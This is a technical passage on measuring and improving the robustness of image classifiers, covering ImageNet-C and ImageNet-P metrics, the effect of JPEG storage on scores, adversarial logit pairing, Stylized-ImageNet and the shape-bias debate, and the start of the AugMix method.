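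Even so, a method can lower the mCE much further through impulse noise than through brightness, because there are many more errors to remove. ResNet-50's error is about 8 points higher with added brightness than on clean images, and removing that difference would lower its mCE by one point. With impulse noise the difference is about 53 points, and removing it would lower the mCE by nearly four points. A method that made ResNet-50 as accurate on all three noise types as on clean images, and changed nothing else, would cut its mCE from 76.7% to about 66%, which would look like a broad improvement. On the benchmark's download page, Hendrycks and Dietterich advise readers to check each paper's results on all fifteen types, because some methods do exceptionally well against noise and others help on some types and hurt on others.

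### Relative mCE

A network can lower its mCE just by becoming better at classifying images in general. If its error fell by one point on clean images and on every kind of corrupted image, its mCE would fall by about 1.3 points, even though corruptions cost it as much accuracy as before. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced a second measure that counts only the rise in error above the clean error:

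$$\text{relative CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}=\frac{\bar E_c^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}}{\bar E_c^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The relative mCE is the average of this ratio over the fifteen types. The paper prints the formula without the inner brackets, so a reader could think the clean error is subtracted only once, from the sum of the errors at the five severities.

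The published results settle the matter. On JPEG compression, ResNet-50 has a CE of 77%, so its average error is about 0.77 × 60.7 = 46.7%. The clean errors are 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet. Subtracting them at every severity gives

$$\frac{46.7-23.9}{60.7-43.5}=\frac{22.8}{17.2}\approx 1.33,$$

which agrees with the published 132% except for rounding. Subtracting them only once would give about 81%.

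In this example, ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on compressed images, but compression lowers its accuracy by 23 points and AlexNet's by only 17. ResNet-50's relative mCE over all fifteen corruption types is 105.0%, so by this measure it is slightly less robust than AlexNet.

Relative mCE also has weaknesses. It is much more sensitive to the easy corruption types, because it divides by the increase in AlexNet's error, which is small for those types. Added brightness raises AlexNet's error by only 13 points, so one point of error on brightness changes the relative mCE by 0.51 points, compared with 0.14 for impulse noise. Bad classifiers can also score well. A program that gave every image the same label would be wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and corrupted images, so it would have a perfect relative mCE of zero.

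### What JPEG storage does to the scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so, as they noted, an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage. Researchers can avoid this by applying the corruption in memory, which means running the corruption code themselves and passing the result to the network without saving a file.

The compression is hard to see, but it can change a score drastically. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an Inception v3, another convolutional network, that they had trained on images with Gaussian noise of varying strength. On Gaussian noise at severity 5, its accuracy was 57% when the noise was added in memory and 10% on the released, compressed files. The network classified one uncompressed noisy image as a space shuttle with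 99% confidence, but classified it as a submarine after compression.

Ford and colleagues also tested an Inception v3 with ordinary training. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption type | Ordinary network, in memory | Noise-trained network, in memory | Ordinary network, released files | Noise-trained network, released files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
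| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 | 34.3 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 32.9 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

When the corrupted images are generated in memory, training on noise adds 27 to 29 points on the three noise types and loses about 6 on fog and contrast. On the released files, the same training adds only 3 to 5 points on noise, and the loss on fog and contrast disappears. A researcher could reach quite different conclusions about the same two networks depending on which version of the images they used.

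Compression lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on Gaussian noise by less than 4 points and the noise-trained network's by 27. The likely reason is that the second network had learned to handle one very specific pattern. In raw Gaussian noise, the random amount added to one pixel is unrelated to the amount added to its neighbor. JPEG compression changes this pattern because it works on small blocks of pixels and discards some of their finest detail. Similarly, networks in the study by Geirhos and colleagues mastered salt-and-pepper noise but failed on uniform noise. Ford and colleagues attributed the drop to compression, though in their appendix they wrote only that this "appears" to be the cause.

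The difference also matters for comparisons between papers. The AlexNet errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich published as a baseline come from the compressed files. If someone tested the noise-trained Inception network on corruptions generated in memory and divided by those AlexNet errors, the three noise types alone would make its mCE about six points lower than on the released files. Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer that researchers use the released files, so that everyone tests on identical images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) deals with the problem by treating the stored and in-memory versions of a corruption as separate test conditions. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem, because its files store the pixel values without compression.

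It is unclear whether the in-memory version or the released files make the better test. A real camera picks up noise at the sensor and then compresses the picture when saving it, so the order in the released files is more realistic. But those files also have a little JPEG damage in all fifteen corruption types, so a method that helps mainly against compression may gain on every one of them.

Other details of the procedure can shift results too. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, includes a rebuilt ImageNet-C whose developers later corrected the file encoding and the order of cropping and resizing. Networks of the same design can also start from different scores. The leaderboard on the benchmark's download page lists an ordinary ResNet-50 with an mCE of 76.7%, but a note there gives 80.6% for the ResNet-50 of Lopes and colleagues. Their method reached 74.3%, an improvement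 of 2.4 points over the standard network and 6.3 over their own.

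## ImageNet-P and the first results of 2019

A classifier that does fairly well on ImageNet-C can still change its prediction when an image barely changes. In a video of a parked bus, its label might switch from "bus" to "tram" and back because the camera shook slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P, the companion to ImageNet-C, to measure this instability, which they thought would undermine users' trust. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) had already reported that one fixed change, too slight for people to notice, fooled modern networks 30% of the time.

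They called the desired property perturbation robustness and defined it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\big)\big],$$

where ε is a small perturbation from a set 𝓔. Unlike corruption robustness, this doesn't depend on the correct label *y*. It compares the classifier's answer with its own answer on the unaltered image, whether or not that answer was right.

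### Sequences of small changes

ImageNet-P contains a sequence of more than 30 frames for each ImageNet validation image and each of ten perturbation types. Six of the types are milder versions of ImageNet-C corruptions: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow and brightness. The other four translate, rotate, scale or tilt the image to imitate a slight change of viewpoint.

In eight of the ten types, the program makes each frame by slightly altering the previous one. A translation sequence, for example, slides the picture sideways one pixel at a time. For the two noise types, the program instead adds new, faint noise to the clean image for every frame.

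Like ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P has four extra types for tuning, which in its case are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and shear. The training rules are also the same, so Hendrycks and Dietterich allowed random cropping even though it overlaps with the translation perturbation.

### Flip probability, flip rate and mFR

The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the classifier's top prediction differs. For *m* sequences of *n* frames each, made with perturbation type *p*, it is

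$$\text{flip probability}=\frac{\text{number of neighbouring pairs with different top predictions}}{m\,(n-1)}.$$

Suppose a sequence has 31 frames, and so 30 pairs of neighbouring frames. A classifier labels the first ten frames "pelican", the next five "toucan", the next eight "pelican" and the last eight "goose". The label changes three times, so the flip probability is 3/30, or 10%.

A network's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's on the same perturbation type. AlexNet's flip probability for translation is 11.0%, so a network with a flip probability of 10% has a flip rate of 91%. The same 10% would give a flip rate of 42% for scaling and 204% for brightness. The mean flip rate (mFR) is the average over the ten perturbation types.

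For noise sequences, the formula compares each frame with the clean first frame instead of its neighbour, because the noise in neighbouring frames is unrelated and there is no gradual change to follow. Comparing neighbours could also hide a failure. If a classifier called every noisy frame a bottle, as one network in the study by Geirhos and colleagues nearly did, its answer would change once, after the clean frame, and then look stable. When each frame is compared with the clean one, every "bottle" counts as a flip unless the picture really shows a bottle.

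In the next table, the last column is the product of the other two.

| Perturbation type | AlexNet's flip probability (%) | ResNet-50's flip rate (%) | ResNet-50's flip probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.7 | 59 | 14.0 |
| Shot noise | 30.1 | 58 | 17.4 |
| Motion blur | 9.3 | 64 | 6.0 |
| Zoom blur | 5.9 | 72 | 4.3 |
| Snow | 11.9 | 63 | 7.5 |
| Brightness | 4.9 | 62 | 3.0 |
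| Translation | 11.0 | 44 | 4.8 |
| Rotation | 13.1 | 52 | 6.8 |
| Tilt | 7.1 | 57 | 4.0 |
| Scaling | 23.5 | 48 | 11.3 |

Dividing by AlexNet's figures weights the perturbations in the mFR more unevenly than the corruptions in the mCE. A one-point change in flip probability changes the mFR by 2.0 points for brightness and by 0.33 for shot noise, a ratio of six to one. The largest such ratio on ImageNet-C is 1.6. A method could therefore improve its mFR considerably by making predictions more stable under perturbations that rarely changed AlexNet's predictions.

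### The top-5 distance

Some applications show users the five most probable labels, and that list can reshuffle while the top answer stays the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich added a second score for this. Let σ(*i*) be the new rank of the label that was in place *i*. Their formula for the distance between the two lists simplifies to

$$d=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big|\,i-\min\{\sigma(i),\,6\}\,\big|.$$

The distance is the total number of places that the labels in the old top five move, counting any label that drops out as moving to sixth place. If the fourth and fifth labels swap, the distance is 2. If only the fifth label drops out, it is 1. Reversing the whole list gives 12, and replacing all five labels gives 15. The mean top-5 distance, or mT5D, is this distance averaged over frames, divided by AlexNet's result and then averaged over the ten types.

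### Stable predictions can be wrong

The mFR shares a weakness with the relative mCE: a program that always gives the same label gets a perfect zero. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, separate the cases that a stability score mixes together. Let *h* be the share of images on which a right answer becomes wrong, *r* the share on which a wrong answer becomes right, and *w* the share on which one wrong answer replaces another. Then

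$$\text{label changes}=h+r+w,\qquad \text{loss of accuracy}=h-r.$$

Flip rate and accuracy do not always change together. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted the images shown to a small vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures. The shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so accuracy barely moved even though more than 1,300 answers changed. Conversely, a classifier that calls a bus a tram in all 31 frames has no flips but is wrong every time. An mFR therefore means little without an accuracy figure.

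### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich used both datasets to check whether years of progress on clean images had also made classifiers more robust. All the networks in the table were trained on ordinary ImageNet images and designed before ImageNet-C existed, so nobody had fitted them to its fifteen corruption types. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | mFR | mT5D |
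|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 | 112.6 | 112.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 | 83.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 | 78.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 | 76.8 |
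| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 | 52.4 | 74.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 | 65.9 |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter while the relative mCE rose slightly. ResNet-50's error is 20 points lower than AlexNet's on clean images and 18 points lower on corrupted ones, so nearly all of the progress carried over to corrupted images. Because the improvement was slightly smaller there, corruptions therefore reduce accuracy more for ResNet-50, by about 37 points compared with 35 for AlexNet.

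Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that higher overall accuracy explained most of the gain and that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". They added that supposedly superhuman classifiers were "decidedly subhuman", though they had not tested people on either dataset.

The first conclusion, that robustness had stood still, depends on subtracting the clean error. This favors AlexNet, which is already wrong on 43.5% of clean images and so has less accuracy to lose. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) instead divides accuracy on altered images by clean accuracy. Applied to ImageNet-C, this measure gives 37% for AlexNet and 51% for ResNet-50, a clear improvement. Neither measure is obviously the right one, so the conclusion is weaker than it sounds.

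Predictions became steadier, changing in an average of 14% of frame comparisons for AlexNet and about 8% for ResNet-50. Even so, a ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% under scaling, or nearly five changes in 30 small steps.

Accuracy on corrupted images and stability under perturbations did not always improve together. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar clean errors, and ResNet-18's mCE is nine points lower, but their mFRs differ by only two points and VGG-11 has the better mT5D. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, lowered VGG-19's mCE by seven points. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that it made the network less robust to perturbations, but only the mT5D got worse, and the mFR improved slightly.

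### What helped in 2019

Larger networks with more connections did best. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, and a ResNeXt splits each block into parallel paths and adds up their results. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE, so its advantage can't come from clean accuracy alone. Larger versions of these networks did better still, and ResNeXt-101 reached an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

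Architecture may not fully explain the improvement. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested another ResNeXt-101, with fewer but wider paths and almost the same clean error (20.7%). Its mCE was 66.6% and its relative mCE 91.1%. The two networks came from different sources, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

Multiscale networks gave a smaller gain. They process coarse and fine representations of the image side by side in every layer, whereas an ordinary convolutional network moves gradually from fine detail to the whole picture. Two designs, Multigrid and MSDNet, reached mCEs of 73.3% and 73.6%, although their clean error of 24.6% was slightly worse than ResNet-50's. Multigrid did especially well on noise, perhaps because the coarse view helps the network ignore stray pixels. Neither design noticeably improved stability on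 ImageNet-P.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried preprocessing the images with contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values within small regions of an image, up to a limit. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for five epochs on images treated this way, and its mCE fell from 76.7% to 74.5%, with small gains on nearly every corruption type. Training on a mix of ordinary and stylised images, which the next section explains, lowered mCE to 69.3%.

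Several plausible ideas for improving robustness failed. A denoising program raised the mCE to 82.1% because it also removed fine detail from images that had no noise. Averaging predictions over ten crops of each image improved accuracy but added no noticeable robustness beyond that. Compact networks were less robust than large ones of similar accuracy. Stability training, which teaches a network to give the same output for an image with and without uniform noise, worsened the mCE at every setting tested and failed even on the benchmark's own noise types. It improved the mFR by only one point.

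### A broken defence that steadied predictions

The most surprising result involved adversarial logit pairing, a defence against deliberate attacks. Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Ordinary adversarial training adds attacked images to the training batches with their correct labels. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, also penalised the network for giving different logits to an image *x* and its attacked copy *x̃*. Writing *z* for the logits, they minimised

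$$J+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\big(z(x^{(i)}),\,z(\tilde{x}^{(i)})\big),$$

where *J* is the usual adversarial training loss, *m* is the number of images in the batch, *L* measures the squared difference, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under attack, when the best earlier defence had 1.5%.

Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced the accuracy to 0.6% in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They allowed their attacks up to 1,000 steps to search for a harmful δ, whereas Kannan and colleagues had allowed at most ten. They attacked the publicly released networks, and Kannan and colleagues replied that their own figures came from other, unreleased ones.

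Hendrycks and Dietterich used Tiny ImageNet-P, the version with 64-pixel images, to test a public ResNet-50 that had been through this training. In relative terms, its flip score was 41% lower and its mT5D 40% lower. This makes some sense because the penalty trains a network to treat nearly identical images alike, which helps with ordinary small changes even if a determined attacker can still fool it. But the result comes from one network on small images, and Hendrycks and Dietterich gave no accuracy figure for it. The pairing may also not be the cause, since *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found no drastic improvement over adversarial training alone, at least against attacks.

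Adversarial training doesn't help with every corruption. Laugros and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on adversarial images from five broad ImageNet classes, such as dogs and birds. This raised the share of clean accuracy that the model kept from 81% to 95% under Gaussian noise and from 78% to 94% under blur. The share fell from 87% to 75% under reduced contrast, and also fell under changes in brightness and colour. The average over ten corruption types stayed at 85%. They concluded that adversarial robustness and corruption robustness are independent, but the average doesn't show that, because large gains and losses cancel out in it. They also measured accuracy under fairly strong corruptions, so adversarial training could still make predictions steadier under weak ones.

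### Stability since 2019

Scores on ImageNet-P have improved considerably. Orhan measured an mFR of 27.8% for a ResNeXt-101 trained on about a billion Instagram images. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) reached 12.2%. It used one network to label 300 million images, then trained another to reproduce those labels from altered copies. The alterations included shifts, rotations and brightness changes, which are also in ImageNet-P, so some of the gain may be specific to the test.

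Small shifts still change the predictions of some later networks. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop of a larger photograph by one pixel, as a slight turn of the camera would. A ResNet-50 predicted the same label 94.5% of the time. The figure was 97.6% for DINOv2, a much larger network trained without labels, but only 94.4% for OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion images from the web.

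Real video is harder than either test suggests. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, took frames from YouTube videos, had people confirm that neighbouring frames looked alike, and scored each network on its worst frame in each group. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 57.0% on single frames to 43.8%. Networks trained on one added corruption, such as noise, blur or JPEG compression, started higher, at 62.3%, and fell to 45.7%. An adversarially trained network lost less, falling from 53.6% to 43.2%, but still ended slightly below the ordinary ResNet-50.

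## Stylized-ImageNet and AugMix: training on altered images, 2018 to 2021

Training on one kind of noise had failed to protect networks against another, and the ImageNet-C rules discouraged training on the benchmark's fifteen corruption types. Researchers who wanted a low mCE therefore looked for other ways to alter training images that would still help with corruptions. Two of their methods, Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) and AugMix, became standard points of comparison. SIN consists of photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, while AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each photograph. Both lowered error rates on ImageNet-C considerably. It is less clear why they work, particularly SIN. Its inventors credited a preference for shape over texture, but researchers could not link that preference to robustness in later experiments.

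### The cue-conflict test

Stylized-ImageNet came out of *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018), which tested whether networks recognise objects mostly by texture, meaning repeated surface detail such as fur or scales. The usual view was that networks combine edges into parts, such as wheels and windows, and parts into whole shapes, such as cars. There was already some evidence for reliance on texture from BagNets, modified ResNet-50s that process an image only in small patches and so can't combine distant parts of an object into a shape. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet still reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet.

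The test used images in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 pictures of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 classes. They kept only pictures that four ordinary networks all recognised, so that a network's answer on a combined image would reflect a choice between two classes it could recognise. A program then merged objects with textures to make 1,280 images. Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of the 16 classes, after being told there was no right or wrong answer.

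The score, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two sources:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant. In a separate experiment, people told to ignore the shape and name the texture still often named the shape.

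### Repainting the training images

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks relied on texture because of their training data. If texture is enough to label most ImageNet photographs, a network can do well in training without learning much about shapes. The researchers therefore made a version of ImageNet in which texture is useless for labeling.

They used style transfer, a technique for redrawing one picture with the colours and brushwork of another. Their version first passes both pictures through a trained network, which turns each into a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one visual pattern appears at each place. Let *x* be a feature map of the photograph and *s* the corresponding map of the painting, with means μ and standard deviations σ. The program replaces *x* with

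$$\sigma(s)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(s).$$

Suppose a map has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for the photograph, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 for the painting. A value of 3 in the photograph's map is one standard deviation above its mean, so it becomes 8, one standard deviation above the painting's mean. The pattern stays strong or weak in the same places, but its average strength and variation now match the painting's. Another network converts the adjusted maps back into an image.

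Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by restyling each ImageNet image once to match a painting chosen at random from 79,434, while keeping its label. Because the choice is random, the new texture carries no information about the object. They checked this with a BagNet, a network that classifies images using only small patches. When trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet, it reached a top-5 accuracy of only 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for a ResNet-50, which can combine distant parts of the image.

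A ResNet-50 trained only on SIN had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22% for the ordinary network. The test images also came from style transfer, so the network might have learned only to ignore textures added that way. To reduce this risk, Geirhos and colleagues made the test images with a different style-transfer method. They also tried images made without style transfer, by cutting the outline of one object out of the texture of another. The SIN-trained network again chose the shape more often than the ordinary one, but these images were harder to interpret.

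### What repainting did for ImageNet-C

The table compares four ways of training a ResNet-50. All figures are percentages. The last two columns are calculated from the published corruption errors and AlexNet's error rates.

| Training images | Clean error | mCE | Average error on corrupted images | Rise above clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 23.9 | 76.7 | 60.8 | 37.0 |
| Repainted images | 39.8 | 77.3 | 60.6 | 20.8 |
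| Both together | 25.4 | 69.3 | 54.8 | 29.4 |
| Both together, then photographs alone | 23.3 | 73.8 | 58.5 | 35.2 |

Training on both kinds of image gave the lowest mCE and improved results on 13 of the 15 corruption types. Corruption error fell most on pixelation and the three noise types, by 14 to 15 points each. It rose by about one point or less on zoom blur and brightness.

Training only on repainted images raised the clean error by 16 points and made the mCE slightly worse. But corruptions lowered this network's accuracy by only 21 points, compared with 37 for the ordinary network. Whether it is more robust therefore depends on the measure, as in the comparison of AlexNet with ResNet-50.

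The model in the last row was trained further on ordinary photographs, which gave it the lowest clean error of the four but undid more than half of the improvement in mCE.

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness to shape. They argued that noise, rain and snow easily disturb local textures, while the shape of an object "remains relatively stable". They thought this could also explain why people cope so well with distortions.

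In Geirhos and colleagues' own results, training on repainted images alone raised the corruption error from 75% to 89% on defocus blur and from 80% to 91% on zoom blur. These results fit the shape explanation poorly, because blur removes fine texture but leaves the coarse outline, so a network that relies on shape should handle it well. They suggested that the paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

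### Separating shape from variety

Repainting the images makes texture useless for recognising objects and shows the network each kind of object in thousands of different colours and surfaces. This variety could produce the robustness by itself, with the preference for shape as a side effect.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) designed training images to separate the effect of shape from the effect of varied painting styles. Their paper, *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, used 20 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18. Some networks trained on edge drawings, which are white outlines on black that a program extracts from the photographs. Edge drawings contain shape and almost no texture, but they lack the variety of the paintings used to make Stylized-ImageNet (SIN). Other networks trained on edge drawings repainted in the same way as SIN,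 or on an equal blend of a repainted edge drawing and the original photograph.

Each of these networks first trained on its special images and then on those images together with photographs. All of them were about 87% accurate on clean photographs, so differences in general ability can't explain their differences on corrupted images. The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images, the resulting shape bias, and the average accuracy over the fifteen corruption types.

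| Training images besides photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Repainted edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge drawings first, repainted photographs later | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Repainted photographs (SIN) | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Repainted edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

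Training only on plain edge drawings more than tripled the shape bias, but accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly. Training on the blended images gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images, even though it produced a lower shape bias than any of the other special training sets. Every network trained on some kind of repainted images became more robust. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that variety of style accounts for the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

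They measured shape preference by counting shape answers, which ranks edge drawings above SIN. SIN ranks first by the original ratio, because its network almost never chose the texture. The conclusion holds with either measure, since the ratio doesn't track accuracy on corrupted images any better than the count does.

Unequal weighting in the second stage of training weakens some of the comparisons. Repainted photographs counted in full, but edge drawings and repainted edge drawings counted only a hundredth as much as photographs, because a larger weight harmed accuracy on clean images. The networks trained on edge drawings therefore had much less exposure to altered images near the end of training, which could explain part of their disadvantage. The comparison between SIN and the blended images avoids this problem, and there the network with far fewer shape answers did slightly better.

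Larger tests gave similar results. With a ResNet-50 on the same 20 classes, accuracy on corrupted images was 58.0% with ordinary training, 52.2% with edge drawings, 78.2% with SIN and 78.1% with the blend. The ranking was much the same for DenseNet-121 and the compact MobileNetV2. On 200 classes, training on edge drawings before SIN increased the number of shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880, but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 52.4% to 47.7%. Taking styles from other ImageNet photographs instead of paintings worked nearly as well.

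Another experiment suggests that ordinary networks already learn features that survive corruption and features that capture shape, but give them little weight. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on photographs, kept all its filters fixed, and adjusted only the scale and offset that its normalisation layers apply to each feature map. When they did this using images with one corruption at a time, accuracy rose from 61% to 83% on speckle noise and from 43% to 77% on Gaussian blur. The same adjustment on SIN images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400.

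### Later doubts about shape bias

Ordinary augmentations can also raise shape bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 with colour distortion, blur, noise and crops that kept more of each picture. Its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2% without any repainting, though its clean accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Blur and noise are also ImageNet-C corruptions, so a network trained this way would probably improve on both the cue-conflict test and the benchmark. Someone who saw only the two scores could easily think one improvement had caused the other.

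*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. Among those without adversarial training, shape bias did not correlate with robustness, but it did correlate with lower clean accuracy. The robustness score averaged results on ImageNet-C and two other test sets, so the comparison doesn't directly test the claim about corruptions. Lower general accuracy could also hide a benefit of shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on this point because their networks were equally accurate on clean images.

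Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, doubt that the cue-conflict test measures a preference for shape. They pointed out that the borrowed texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage with networks. The people in the original study answered by clicking on icons that showed shapes. Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts.

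That conclusion may be too strong, because texture and shape were not removed equally. By their own measures, the smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. A network could depend heavily on texture and still do well with half of it. The results do show that "texture" in the original test included more than surface patterns.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to measuring shape bias as a ratio. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that gets them right on 80% and 20%. A network's score can therefore rise because it has become worse at texture, even if it is no better at shape. When Kim and colleagues let networks choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average network named the shape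 on 4% of the cue-conflict images, the texture on 21%, and neither on most of them.

Recent papers still use the shape explanation. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) proposes training methods to strengthen shape bias and so improve corruption robustness, and *ODF-Net* (2026) describes SIN as improving robustness by shifting networks towards shape. Such methods may well work, but a lower error on ImageNet-C doesn't show that shape is the reason. The evidence that training on repainted images helps with many corruptions is much stronger than the evidence that it helps by increasing shape bias.

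### How AugMix works

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) designed *AugMix* to produce training images that differ widely from one another but stay recognisable. Applying many alterations in a row gives variety but soon degrades the image, so they applied short chains of alterations to separate copies of a photograph and then blended the copies.

The method has nine basic operations. Five are geometric: rotation, and shifting or slanting the image horizontally or vertically. The other four change the colour values:

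- **Posterising** reduces the number of distinct colour levels.
- **Solarising** inverts the bright pixels.
- **Equalising** spreads the brightness levels evenly.
- **Autocontrast** stretches the levels to the full range.

For each training photograph *x*, the program does the following.

1. It draws three weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ that add up to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution, which at the default setting makes every such combination equally likely.
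2. It builds three chains, each of one to three randomly chosen operations. Where an operation can vary in strength, as rotation can, the strength is random too.
3. It applies each chain to its own copy of the photograph and averages the three results pixel by pixel with the weights.
4. It draws a number *m* between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, which is uniform at the default setting, and blends the average with the original photograph.

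The result is

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x).$$

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and *m* is 0.4. The original photograph then makes up 0.4 of the new image, the first chain 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, the second 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the third 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the original and 160, 40 and 100 in the three altered copies, its new brightness is 40 + 48 + 7.2 + 12 = 107.2. If one chain rotates the photograph and another shifts it, the new image looks like the photograph with faint, displaced copies of itself on top.

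At the default settings, the original makes up half of the new image on average, and each chain makes up a sixth. But the proportions vary widely, and when *m* is near zero, the new image contains almost none of the original.

### The consistency loss

AugMix also changes what the network learns from these images. For each photograph, the program makes two different blended versions. The network then produces three sets of class probabilities: *p*₀ for the original, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two blends. Training minimises

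$$\mathcal{L}(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2),$$

where the first term is the usual penalty for a wrong answer on the original photograph and λ sets the weight of the second. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much several probability distributions disagree. To compute it, the program averages the three distributions into *M* = (*p*₀ + *p*₁ + *p*₂)/3 and measures how far each lies from that average:

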